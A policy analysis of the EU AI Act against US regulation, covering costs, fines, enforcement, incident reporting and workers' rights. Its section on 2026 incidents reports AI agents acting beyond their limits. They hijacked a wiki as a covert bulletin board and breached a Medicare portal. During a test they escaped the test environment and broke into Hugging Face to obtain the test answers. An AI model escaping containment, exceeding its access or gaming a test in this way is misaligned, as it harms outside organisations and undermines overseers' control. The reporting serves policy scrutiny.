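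Companies outside the high-risk class have much less to do, and many small firms have hardly thought about the Act. *SMEs are aware of the possible impact, but do not act*, based on a June 2025 survey of 651 entrepreneurs by the Dutch chamber of commerce (KVK), found that they were still largely unfamiliar with it. The Act is unlikely to have deterred owners who have barely heard of it, except through a cautious supplier or customer.

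Other surveys deserve more caution. ACT, a trade association for app developers, reports that small technology firms in the EU and UK lose an average of €94,000 to €322,000 a year to delayed AI models and launches. The UK has no AI Act, so the figure cannot measure the Act's effect. KI Bundesverband, the German AI Association, publicised a survey in which 73% of venture capital funds expected the Act to make European AI start-ups less competitive. Whittaker says 15 funds took part, so the 73% represents about 11 funds.

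### How large a fine Microsoft could face

For the biggest providers, the dispute is mainly about fines. In *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation*, an article for ITIF, Nagrath (2026) objects that the Act's turnover-based fines also count revenue from businesses unrelated to AI. Microsoft, her example, had revenue of $281.7 billion in fiscal year 2025, while its AI business was generating revenue at a rate of $13 billion a year.

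| Breach | Ceiling | Maximum for Microsoft | Compared with $13 billion of AI revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | 7% | $19.7 billion | 152% |
| Duties on high-risk systems, transparency duties, and duties on general-purpose models | 3% | $8.5 billion | 65% |
| False or misleading information to authorities | 1% | $2.8 billion | 22% |

Nagrath argues that a fine can be far larger than the revenue of the AI product involved. For Microsoft's AI business as a whole, this is true only at the 7% ceiling, which applies to practices such as social scoring. But her article is mainly about the cost of complying with the rules for high-risk systems and general-purpose models, where the ceiling is 3%. She mentions "lower thresholds" for less serious violations without saying that they cover those rules. Even a 3% fine could exceed what Microsoft earns from a single model or from AI customers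 in Europe, so her point about proportion still has some force, though much less than the 7% figure suggests.

These numbers are maximums, and the Act requires authorities to consider how serious a breach was and whether it was intentional. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has a similar design, with a maximum of 4% of annual revenue. The largest GDPR fine in the law's first seven years was €1.2 billion, against Meta in 2023, or about 1% of the company's annual revenue.

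Nagrath also argues that the Act puts American companies at a disadvantage against Chinese ones. Of the 12 developers likely to have trained models above the Act's threshold for systemic risk, seven are American and one is European. Chinese companies pay little because they sell little in Europe. But American companies bear most of the cost because they sell the most there, which is also why they earn most of the revenue. If DeepSeek won a large share of the European market, the same duties and percentages would apply to it.

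### How far Europe is behind

American developers produced 40 notable AI models in 2024, Chinese developers produced 14, and European developers produced three, according to the Stanford AI Index figures that Nagrath cites. About 70% of foundation models since 2017 came from the United States.

The investment gap is also very large. The Next Web's *Why EU business AI adoption is rising and still not catching up* cites OECD figures showing that American firms received about three-quarters of the world's AI venture capital in 2025, or around $194 billion. But a few very large deals distort such totals. *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026) found that very large deals made up about 73% of global AI investment by value. When one American developer raises tens of billions of dollars, the transatlantic gap grows even if nothing has changed for European start-ups.

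Adoption gives a better picture of ordinary businesses. In the EU, the share of companies using AI rose from 7.7% in 2021 to 20.0% in 2025, according to data.europa.eu, the EU's data portal. AIDAQ's *Digitalisation of the Economy* reports a 2026 survey of 604 companies in Germany with at least 20 employees, in which 41% used AI, up from 17% a year earlier. So use of AI more than doubled while the first parts of the Act were taking effect, though it might have grown faster without the Act. Comparisons with the United States are rough, because its official survey uses a different question and includes the smallest employers.

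In 2025, 42% of Danish companies used AI, compared with 9% of Greek companies, according to Eurostat figures published by BCCI, the Bulgarian chamber of commerce. The AI Act applies in both countries, so other causes must explain the difference.

### Other reasons for the gap

Europe was already behind when the Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, and the 2024 model count ended months before the Act's duties on general-purpose models began. The Act therefore cannot have caused most of the gap, though it could still make the gap wider or harder to close.

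The best-known account of the other causes is Mario Draghi's *The Future of European Competitiveness* (2024). Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, wrote it at the Commission's request. He found that the EU raised 5% of the world's venture capital funds, while the United States raised 52%. European savers keep more of their money in banks than Americans do, and banks rarely lend to young companies with no profits and little property. Training a frontier model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars before the developer has any customers, so a lack of venture capital matters more in AI than in most industries.

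European companies also paid two to three times as much for electricity as American ones, which makes it expensive to run a data centre in much of Europe. Companies expanding beyond their home country face different languages, tax systems and insolvency laws. Of 147 European start-ups that reached a value of $1 billion between 2008 and 2021, 40 had moved their headquarters abroad, mostly to the United States. Founders, engineers and later tax revenue often go with the headquarters.

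Draghi also blames regulation. He counted around 100 EU laws on technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks, and in September 2025 he called for a pause in the rules on high-risk AI. His report therefore gives little support to the claim that the AI Act is blameless or to the claim that it is the main problem.

BCCI reports that among EU companies that had considered AI but not adopted it, 70% cited a lack of expertise, 54% unclear legal consequences and 53% data protection. These companies were only 11.1% of EU firms with ten or more staff, so about 6% of all such firms cited legal uncertainty. Far more had never considered using AI. "Legal consequences" can also mean copyright or liability for mistakes, so the AI Act accounts for only part of this uncertainty.

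Survey results also depend on the question. In an earlier Bitkom survey, 53% of German companies named legal hurdles and ambiguities as an obstacle to AI, according to Euro Security's *German Bitkom*. When the German chambers of commerce asked about digitalisation in general, 58% of companies said they lacked time and nearly a third named legal uncertainty (DIHK, 2026). These surveys are consistent with The Next Web's conclusion that regulation explains some of Europe's low AI adoption, but "not as much as the lobbyists would like".

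### Products that arrived late in the EU

Companies or regulators usually blamed a law other than the AI Act for the best-known cases in 2023 and 2024 of AI products reaching Europeans later than Americans. Critics of the Act often point to such delays.

| Product | What happened | Law blamed |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | OpenAI blocked it in Italy for four weeks in spring 2023 after an order from the Italian privacy regulator | Data protection |
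| Google's Bard chatbot | Google postponed the EU launch in June 2023 and released it a month later with privacy changes | Data protection |
| Meta AI | Meta paused the EU launch in June 2024 after a request from the Irish regulator, and released a limited version in March 2025 | Data protection |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | Apple held it back in 2024 and released it in the EU in spring 2025 | Digital Markets Act, a competition law |
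| Meta's multimodal Llama models | Meta withheld them from the EU in July 2024 | "Unpredictable" regulation, reportedly data protection |

Apple's case most clearly involved the Digital Markets Act, which makes the largest platforms open some of their functions to competitors. That law covered the iPhone's operating system but not the Mac's, and Apple offered the same AI features on Macs in the EU months earlier than on iPhones. The AI Act would have treated the two devices alike.

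It is less clear whether the AI Act delayed OpenAI's advanced voice mode. OpenAI left out the EU when it released the feature widely in September 2024, and EU users got it about a month later. Some commentators suspected that the reason was the Act's ban on inferring emotions at work and in schools. But the ban had not yet taken effect, and OpenAI also left out the UK and Switzerland, which have no such law.

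Companies have reasons to exaggerate the role of regulation, since users waiting for a product may put pressure on Brussels. A delay can also be useful, as with Bard, which reached Europeans with better privacy information. Still, these delays did happen, and a developer in Madrid who can't use a new model loses time whichever law is responsible. The delays are good evidence that European digital law as a whole slows some launches, but they provide very little evidence about the AI Act, whose duties on general-purpose models began only in August 2025.

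### What happened after the GDPR

Economists have studied the effects of the GDPR since it took effect in May 2018. Their research is the nearest available guide to what the AI Act might do.

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. The GDPR caused about a third of the available apps to disappear, and the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. The drop in new apps matters more than the disappearance of existing ones, because nobody can tell in advance which new app will become popular.

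*The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021) compared young technology companies in the EU with American ones before and after the GDPR took effect. The European companies completed fewer funding rounds and raised less money. This method assumes that investment on both sides would have changed in the same way without the GDPR, which is hard to prove when American markets are booming.

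The GDPR also seems to have helped large companies. In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) examined more than 27,000 websites and the outside suppliers of their advertising, analytics and similar services. A week after the law took effect, the websites used 15% fewer suppliers for EU visitors. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, and market concentration rose by 17%. Hacker and colleagues heard something similar from companies whose customers were moving to big AI providers.

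These studies justify some concern about the AI Act, especially for small providers of high-risk systems. But the GDPR applied at once to nearly every organisation that handled personal data, while the AI Act's heavy duties apply to a limited list of uses and start in stages. An app developer could also leave Europe without losing much, whereas a company that makes hiring software for German employers would lose its main customers. The studies also measure only what businesses lost, not the privacy people gained or the unwanted data collection that stopped when an app disappeared.

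### What the American approach costs

The United States has no federal AI law, so it has no compliance estimate comparable to the Commission's. American developers still face costs from differing state laws, sudden policy changes and lawsuits.

Differing state laws still cost frontier developers little, because the laws in California, New York and Illinois are so similar. Compliance is harder for companies that sell ordinary AI products, because the laws that apply to them vary more. New York City requires a yearly bias audit of many hiring tools. Illinois prohibits employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, while Texas prohibits only intentional discrimination. A company that sells one hiring tool nationwide needs a lawyer to keep track of these rules. In Europe it will have more duties, but they will be mostly the same in every country.

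States also change their rules. Colorado passed a law on high-risk AI in 2024, then in August 2025 postponed its start date from February to June 2026, so companies that had prepared early gained as little from doing so as their European counterparts did.

Federal policy reversals can cost companies more than complying with the EU AI Act. Anthropic faced a reversal in June 2026, when the government restricted its models for 18 days, and the chip maker Nvidia faced one in April 2025, when the government suddenly required a licence to sell its H20 chip to China. Nvidia recorded a $4.5 billion charge, mostly for chips it could no longer sell, and in July the government said it would allow sales again. The charge was several times what the Commission expects all providers of high-risk AI systems in Europe to spend on compliance in a year, although an export control serves a different purpose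 from a safety law and a chip maker is not a model developer.

Lawsuits are the most distinctive American cost. Facebook paid $650 million to settle a class action under an Illinois biometric data law over a feature that recognised people's faces in photographs and suggested their names. In 2024 its parent company, Meta, agreed to pay Texas $1.4 billion over facial recognition under a different state law. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion for downloading pirated copies of their books, which was more than the biggest GDPR fine up to then.

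A developer can budget for an audit more easily than for a lawsuit, because the cost of a lawsuit comes years later and depends on a judge or jury. Very large companies can survive lawsuits and may even prefer that risk to paperwork. A start-up might never be sued, but a single case could bankrupt it. The EU is becoming a little more like the US in this respect, as its new product liability rules, which expressly cover software, apply to products sold after 9 December 2026.

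Which approach costs more depends on the developer. For a small company that makes credit-scoring or hiring software, the AI Act will probably cost more, because the expense of complying is certain and comes before the first sale. For a frontier developer, American lawsuits and sudden federal restrictions have so far cost much more than complying with the AI Act.

### What a fair test would need

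A fair test of the Act's effect would compare companies that have its heavy duties with similar companies that don't. The Act's list of high-risk uses makes this possible because it includes software that scores people for loans but not software that detects financial fraud. Companies that make either kind sell to banks, hire similar engineers and depend on the same investors. If the credit-scoring companies launched fewer products or raised less money than the fraud-detection companies after December 2027, the Act would be a likely cause. Comparing all of Europe with all of America would mix the Act's effect with those of energy prices, capital markets and the GDPR.

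Timing also makes the Act's effect on innovation hard to measure. Companies have known about the Act since 2021, so some may have changed their plans long before it applied. Others may hurry to release products before December 2027 to benefit from the exemption for older systems. Launches would then rise just before the deadline and fall just after it, and comparing the two periods would exaggerate any slowdown the Act causes. Researchers should start collecting data now and follow the companies for several years.

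They also need better measures. *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* shows that the current ones are fragile. In one dataset, IT infrastructure's share of European AI venture capital in 2025 fell from 65% to 28% when the data were limited to EU member states, mostly because of a single entry. A link between venture capital and later hiring in AI appeared under one statistical method but not another. The number of companies that get funding would be more informative than the total amount, which one huge deal can change.

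Finally, a test should measure the benefits the Act is supposed to produce. The UK government's *Evidence to support the analysis of impacts for artificial intelligence governance* criticises the 2021 study for stopping at compliance costs and leaving out consumer trust, prices and market uncertainty. For credit scoring, researchers could check whether error rates fell for young people and recent immigrants, and whether banks bought more software once they had reason to trust it. The Commission plans to evaluate the Act in 2029. By then the duties on credit scoring will have applied for two years at most, and those on AI in medical devices for little more than one.

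## Do binding rules or pledges change what frontier developers do?

The AI Act's duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, so there is already some evidence of their effect. The best evidence comes from 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic lost control of some of their models and had to decide whom to tell. The companies' conduct is better evidence of the value of laws and pledges than the wording of those documents.

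### The EU Code of Practice

The Act states the duties on models in general terms, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice explains how to meet them. Independent experts wrote the code after consulting companies and civil society groups, and the Commission published it in July 2025. It has three chapters:

- The transparency chapter contains a form on which a developer records a model's size, training process, energy use and permitted uses.
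- The copyright chapter commits developers not to bypass paywalls when they collect training data, and to respect websites that refuse automated collection.
- The safety and security chapter is for systemic-risk models only. The developer writes a safety framework, sends the AI Office a report on each new model, and normally brings in outside evaluators.

The code's safety chapter also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a guide by the law firm act legal, quotes Article 55 of the Act, which requires providers to report these incidents "without undue delay". Under the code, a first report is due within two days if a model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death, and fifteen days for other serious harm. The guide adds that filing a report is not an admission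 of wrongdoing.

Signing the EU code of practice is voluntary, but it covers duties that are legally binding. A developer that does not sign must "demonstrate compliance through other means", according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Only a harmonised standard can create a presumption of conformity, so signing does not, but the Commission may consider a company's commitments under the code when it sets a fine. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. A company that abandons the code still has the same legal duties, unlike one that abandons the White House accord.

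The code had 26 signatories at the start of August 2025, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). A later list from the European Commission has 21 names, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Google signed but warned that the code and the Act could slow AI development in Europe.

Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Elon Musk's xAI, which has since become part of SpaceX, signed only the safety chapter and called the copyright rules overreach, so it must show in some other way that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed by January 2026, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an encyclopedia article.

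Meta did sign the White House accord in September 2026. It had objected to the code's legal consequences, and the accord has hardly any.

### Testing the Brussels effect

In 2012 the legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the way foreign companies adopt EU rules worldwide. It happens when a company needs the European market and finds it cheaper to make one product for everyone than a separate one for Europe. Frontier models seem to fit this pattern, because a developer trains each one once at great expense. But a developer can also release a model later in Europe, or send documents only to the AI Office.

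Anthropic published a safety framework in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024, all before the EU AI Act entered into force. That same month, leading developers signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to publish frameworks before a summit in Paris in February 2025. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published theirs in February. This is good evidence that a pledge can change what companies do, at least if it is public and has a deadline.

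The same pledge constrained companies much less once they had published their safety frameworks. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a safety report about three weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused Google of breaking its Seoul pledge, but no authority could fine it. In April, OpenAI revised its framework to let it relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

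State law probably influences what developers now publish more than EU rules do. Under the EU code, developers send their full frameworks to the AI Office and publish a summary only if that helps address systemic risks. California has required large developers to publish their frameworks since January 2026, and Anthropic released a separate compliance framework for that law in December 2025.

The EU may have had more effect on reports about individual models. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report, and researchers at rival companies criticised the omission. The company published a report on 20 August, less than three weeks after it had signed the safety chapter and the EU duties had begun. The timing suggests that European law mattered, though the criticism alone might have led xAI to publish.

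Training-data summaries are the clearest European addition, because the Act requires them and the Commission supplies a template. Many developers still published very little or nothing in the first year, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Some did not have to publish yet, because models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The requirement was binding for newer models, but nobody could enforce it until August 2026, and during that year it was little more effective than a pledge.

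The Act's influence is easier to find outside the frontier laboratories. Nearly half of the companies that cite it in their governance disclosures are not legally required to follow it, according to research reported in Euronews' *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (2026). But a company can cite a law without changing its products. For frontier developers, the Brussels effect so far consists mainly of extra documents, many of them confidential. There is little sign that any developer has changed how it trains or tests models worldwide because of the EU.

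### What the AI Office has done since August

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), published the next day, described a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and new online tools for complaints and whistleblowers. Before then, about 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. Fortune (2026) reported that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies.

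The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers in the EU. Many reports give 1 September, when the Commission confirmed to journalists that it had written to more than 30 companies. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said the questions mostly concerned safety and copyright (AFP, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*, 2026). The Commission did not name the recipients, but *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported that they were in the United States, Europe and Asia.

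Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told Euractiv that the office's safety questions covered how developers stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. The office sent its copyright questions to companies that had not published a training-data summary or had ignored informal enquiries.

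A company must answer a formal request. If it doesn't, the Commission can send another and then impose a fine. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission can also fine a company for a false or incomplete answer. Before ordering a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, the Commission normally holds talks in which the developer can offer commitments, which the Commission can then make binding.

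On 11 September Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and mentioned that the Commission could recall models. The Commission would not say then whether OpenAI or Anthropic had received a formal request. Virkkunen had said in August that some developers had not received one because the office was already in close contact with them.

By mid-October, the EU AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their models broke into other organisations' systems, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of the Euronews story, reports that the office sent them because it found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. This is the best example so far of a binding power adding something to voluntary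 cooperation. However, requests are an early step, and the Commission had announced no fine against a model developer by early December.

Constantin (2026) reported in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers also dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and both companies' models were undergoing tests. On the other side, the duty to manage systemic risk would be much less useful if it did not cover a model that attacked someone during a test. The exemption is also harder to claim if the model is already on sale.

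### Who disclosed the 2026 incidents

In the five best-known cases, developers did not always tell the public or the authorities first.

| Incident | When it happened | How it came to light | Formal report to the AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents take over a German-language wiki | May and June | Outside researchers and Reuters, 4 September | Yes, according to the Commission, but accounts conflict |
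| OpenAI agents target RubyGems, a software registry | May | Outside researchers, 11 September | None by 18 September |
| OpenAI agent breaches an Australian Medicare portal | June | The Australian government learned in September | Not known |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face, a platform for AI models | July | Hugging Face, 16 July | Yes |
| Anthropic models enter three organisations' systems | By July | Anthropic, 31 July | Not known |

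OpenAI's agents left more than 15,000 edits on DseWiki, a German programming wiki, and nobody noticed until late August, according to Stanciuc's *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* (2026). The agents used the site as a bulletin board for other agents. Reuters, as quoted by Irwin, reported that OpenAI officials had known for weeks and kept quiet. Its story, *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026), drew on outside research and two people familiar with the matter. OpenAI publicly confirmed the incident the day after the story appeared.

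The EU duty to report serious incidents already applied in May. But the Act defines a serious incident as one involving death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Thousands of unwanted edits to a wiki hardly fit this definition, so Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, questions whether OpenAI had to report them.

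Sources disagree about whether OpenAI reported the incident. According to Cornelißen, the Commission told Reuters on 7 September that OpenAI had filed a report, but Regnier would not say when it arrived. On 18 September, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* stated that OpenAI had not reported the incident. The Commission's direct confirmation is the stronger evidence, and Euractiv may have meant that OpenAI reported nothing before the story broke. In either case, the public learned about the incident from outsiders, not because of a law or a pledge.

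The agents took over the wiki before the AI Office could fine anyone, so the case tests the reporting duty more than the penalty. But if OpenAI found out only in August, at least part of any delay in reporting came after the office's powers began. Regnier withheld the date of OpenAI's report. A report filed in August would suggest that the duty worked without press pressure, whereas one filed after 4 September would suggest that OpenAI was responding to the press.

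The magazine Information Age reported in November that an OpenAI agent had breached a portal holding Medicare data in June, and that the Australian government learned of the breach in September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

It is hard to find a law that clearly required OpenAI to tell Australia sooner. In July 2025, only China and the EU had made incident reporting compulsory for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). EU law requires reports to the AI Office and, where appropriate, European national authorities, so Australia would not necessarily have learned of a report. California's law requires reports only to the state, and only about much more serious events. A government can therefore wait three months to learn that its own systems were breached,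 even though no developer has clearly broken an AI law.

The Hugging Face breach shows European and American law working differently on the same facts. OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could carry out cyberattacks, with some safety filters turned off, when the models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to get the test answers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI said five days later that its models were responsible.

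Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, examined whether state law required this disclosure. California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically, although only California's law was in force. Three of the definition's four categories need actual harm, from bodily injury upwards. The fourth needs all of the following:

1. The model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring.
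2. It does so outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour.
3. The incident shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

Arnold and Llerena think the third condition is the hardest to meet, because the breach did limited financial damage and injured nobody. They conclude that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report, and that even a mandatory report would have needed little more than a date and a short summary. They rightly object that officials often need a report to tell whether the conditions are met.

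In Europe, OpenAI notified the AI Office of the breach. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch and Hannes Bastians (2026) argue that the breach was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the breach from a company blog post, according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article from the Chinese business news site Yicai. Both accounts can be true if the notice arrived late, or if the office received it and did not tell Parliament. Confidential reports may help a regulator, but they do little to help other companies protect themselves.

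A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI sent no formal report about the RubyGems incident. The researchers who revealed the incident said the agents had tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and public information, and that it could not confirm the attempted attack. Euractiv infers that OpenAI may read "serious incident" narrowly. That is plausible, and the Act's wording allows such a reading. The Commission could solve much of this problem by publishing examples of what it expects companies to report.

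Of the two developers, only Anthropic clearly announced a case before outsiders did, and no American law appears to have required it to, so voluntary disclosure can work. Its weakness is that a company that discloses promptly attracts criticism that a quieter competitor avoids, at least until somebody investigates the competitor.

Developers changed their conduct after the summer. In mid-September the heads of leading laboratories agreed to strengthen their safety work, and OpenAI announced an internal framework for reporting incidents faster. By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune. These steps followed press reports, public warnings from current and former employees, and the Commission's talk of recalls, all within a few weeks. Publicity probably mattered most, because OpenAI had the same EU duty in the spring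 and disclosed little. Companies signed the White House accord on 29 September, after the laboratories' agreement and OpenAI's new framework.

### Converging on frameworks, or only Europe can compel

One view is that the two systems matter less than they seem to, because both now depend on safety frameworks. CSIS compared nine texts, including state bills, the safety chapter of the EU code, the Seoul commitments and a proposal from Anthropic. Under all nine, developers are expected to write a safety framework, assess and reduce risks, and publish at least part of the framework. The state bills that passed mostly matched what companies were already doing, while more demanding ones failed. California and New York dropped mandatory outside evaluation during drafting, and none of the newer bills CSIS examined in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York would require developers to be able to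 shut a model down completely.

This agreement lets developers reuse most of their work, and it is largely on terms that the industry had already accepted. CSIS found that the EU still covers more models and more kinds of harm, including large-scale manipulation and violations of rights, while American bills concentrate on catastrophic risk.

The 2026 incidents are evidence against relying on frameworks alone. OpenAI had published a framework more than two years before its agents took over the wiki, and it still took months to notice the takeover. A framework describes what a company intends to do, and somebody must be able to check whether the company did it. Outside auditors could do some of this checking, as Illinois will require from 2028.

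US authorities can also compel frontier developers to act. The Commerce Department's letter in June made Anthropic switch off two models, a stronger measure than the EU's AI Office has taken against any developer. California can fine a developer that breaks its own published framework. American courts can also make a company hand over internal documents in a lawsuit.

Of the authorities discussed here, only the AI Office has a standing power, set out in a published law, to demand safety documents from any developer of systemic-risk models and to test those models. It does not have to prove an offence first. American officials mostly depend on agreements that a company can leave, or on an untested reading of export law. The AI Office has barely used its power, but the power still gives it an advantage, because a developer negotiating over voluntary disclosure knows that a formal request may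 follow.

### American pressure on Brussels

The Commission must also be willing to use these powers against American companies despite their government's objections. In February 2025 Trump threatened tariffs in response to foreign digital taxes, fines and rules that he considered unfair to American firms. That April the US mission to the EU wrote to the Commission to oppose the draft Code of Practice. When the Commission confirmed the code in August, the administration accused it of forcing American companies to sign, as Bertuzzi reported.

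US pressure over the EU's digital rules then grew. In November 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, linked lower tariffs on European steel and aluminium to changes in those rules. In December the State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner, and four campaigners from entering the United States, mainly over European rules on online content.

The Digital Omnibus left the duties on frontier models largely intact and gave the AI Office more power, so Washington gained very little from it if the main US aim was to protect American frontier developers. Some critics see the amendment as a concession to Washington because the Commission proposed it during this dispute, but European companies had wanted a delay too.

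US pressure could still have made enforcement more cautious. The Commission has not named most of the companies it questioned, and it spoke of recalls without opening a public case. But a new regulator would probably start with requests for information anyway, so this caution is not evidence that tariff threats worked. Washington's position has also become harder to defend. The Supreme Court struck down the president's emergency tariffs in February 2026, though other trade laws still allow him to impose some. And since October the White House has told AI companies that reporting incidents is "not optional", which makes it awkward to object when Brussels asks the same companies for reports. A fine against OpenAI or Anthropic would test the Commission's willingness to enforce the rules much more than its requests for information have.

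## Rights of workers managed by algorithms

Suppose Ana, who is 52, applies for a job at a parcel warehouse. The company's software, trained on past hiring decisions, scores each of the 800 applicants, and the manager opens only the 20 highest-scoring applications. Ana's isn't among them, but she gets a job there a year later. The same software then rates her every week on her scanning speed and breaks, suggests her shifts, and recommends warnings for staff with low ratings.

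Ana's rights to learn about the software and to contest or refuse it depend on where the warehouse is. In Dortmund she has rights under data protection law and German labour law, but most of the AI Act's workplace rights do not apply yet. In the United States she would rely mainly on discrimination law and any protections her state or city has added to it.

### How many employers use these tools

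*Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* (Aloisi and De Stefano, 2026) reports that, in an October 2026 Eurobarometer survey for the European Commission, 42% of small, medium-sized and mid-cap EU companies used AI or algorithmic management. The article's subheading gives this as the share using AI for staffing decisions, which is probably too high, because a company that only uses a chatbot to draft letters also uses AI. The article also reports that 36% were using these tools to monitor performance. If that means 36% of the companies using AI or algorithmic management, about 15% of all companies surveyed monitor performance this way.

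Employers often explain little about the digital tools they use to manage work. Demokraatti cites another Eurobarometer in which 62% of respondents knew that their employer used such tools, but only 18% had received a detailed explanation. The question also covered tools without AI.

Aloisi and De Stefano also cite research by Eurofound, an EU agency, that links algorithmic performance monitoring to more job strain, exhaustion and conflict between work and family. This is a correlation, and it may arise because employers install such software mostly in jobs that were already stressful.

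### Applying for the job in Dortmund

The main workplace rule of the AI Act already in force is the ban on using AI to infer workers' emotions, which has applied since February 2025. The Commission's guidelines extend the ban to job applicants, so an employer may not use software that judges an applicant's enthusiasm from their face or voice in a video interview. The guidelines limit the ban to biometric data, so software may still assess the tone of a cover letter. Systems that detect tiredness are also outside the ban, because the Act treats tiredness as a physical state.

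Ranking software is legal but high-risk. The employment entry in Annex III covers software that targets job advertisements, filters applications or evaluates candidates. It also covers software used to decide on promotion or dismissal, assign tasks based on people's behaviour or traits, or monitor and evaluate performance. Both of the warehouse's uses are therefore on the list, but the resulting duties start on 2 December 2027.

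From then on, the company must tell Ana that it uses the software. If it rejects her, Article 86 gives her the same right to an explanation as someone refused a loan. She cannot refuse to let the software score her. The Act sets maximum fines for employers that ignore their duties under Article 26 but none for breaching Article 86, so the penalty for refusing an explanation depends on national law.

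Ana might never get these rights, because the exemption for older systems also covers the companies that use them. If a ranking tool was on sale before December 2027 and its design has not changed significantly, her employer could keep using it without having to give her notice or an explanation under the Act.

For now, Ana's best option is the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. She can ask the company for a copy of her data, including her score, and the company must normally answer within a month. Article 22 also restricts decisions that software makes alone and that significantly affect someone. If nobody opened Ana's application because of her score, she has a strong argument that the software made the decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can be an automated decision when a lender relies heavily on it, and the same reasoning applies to a hiring score.

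The company could reply that it cannot handle 800 applications without automation. Even if a court accepted that, the company would have to give Ana meaningful information about the logic of the decision, hear her side and let a person review it. But if a manager had looked at every application, Article 22 of the GDPR might not apply, so these cases often depend on whether a person really considered the application before the decision was made.

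German discrimination law would also let her claim compensation for age bias, normally within two months of the rejection. The GDPR gives the company up to a month to answer her data request.

### Getting a weekly rating in Dortmund

Once Ana works at the warehouse, a works council elected by the staff could help her more than the AI Act. Under German law, an employer needs the council's agreement to introduce technology that can monitor behaviour or performance. If they cannot agree, a conciliation board decides. The council could insist that a low rating never automatically leads to a warning, or that the company delete scanning data after a month. It can also bring in an AI expert at the employer's expense.

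Well under half of private-sector employees in Germany have a works council, and many other EU countries give staff representatives less power than German works councils have. The general EU rule, a 2002 directive, requires companies above a certain size to inform and consult representatives about major changes in how they organise work, but the employer can then go ahead without their consent.

From December 2027, the AI Act will require employers to inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system on them, but not to consult them. Unlike a public employer, a private warehouse operator will not have to assess the system's effect on fundamental rights. The GDPR does not settle when an employer may monitor staff, according to *Towards a quality jobs act* (Pape, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service.

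Aloisi and De Stefano also point out that neither data protection law nor the AI Act limits how fast someone has to work, and that the AI Act does not cover software outside its definition of AI. If the warehouse used a simple formula that flagged anyone who scanned fewer than 90 parcels an hour, Ana would probably have no rights under the Act, although the effect on her would be the same.

She has more protection against dismissal. Except at the smallest companies, German law requires an employer to have a valid reason for dismissing someone after six months in the job. A labour court can review that reason, and a low score from a program does not automatically qualify as one.

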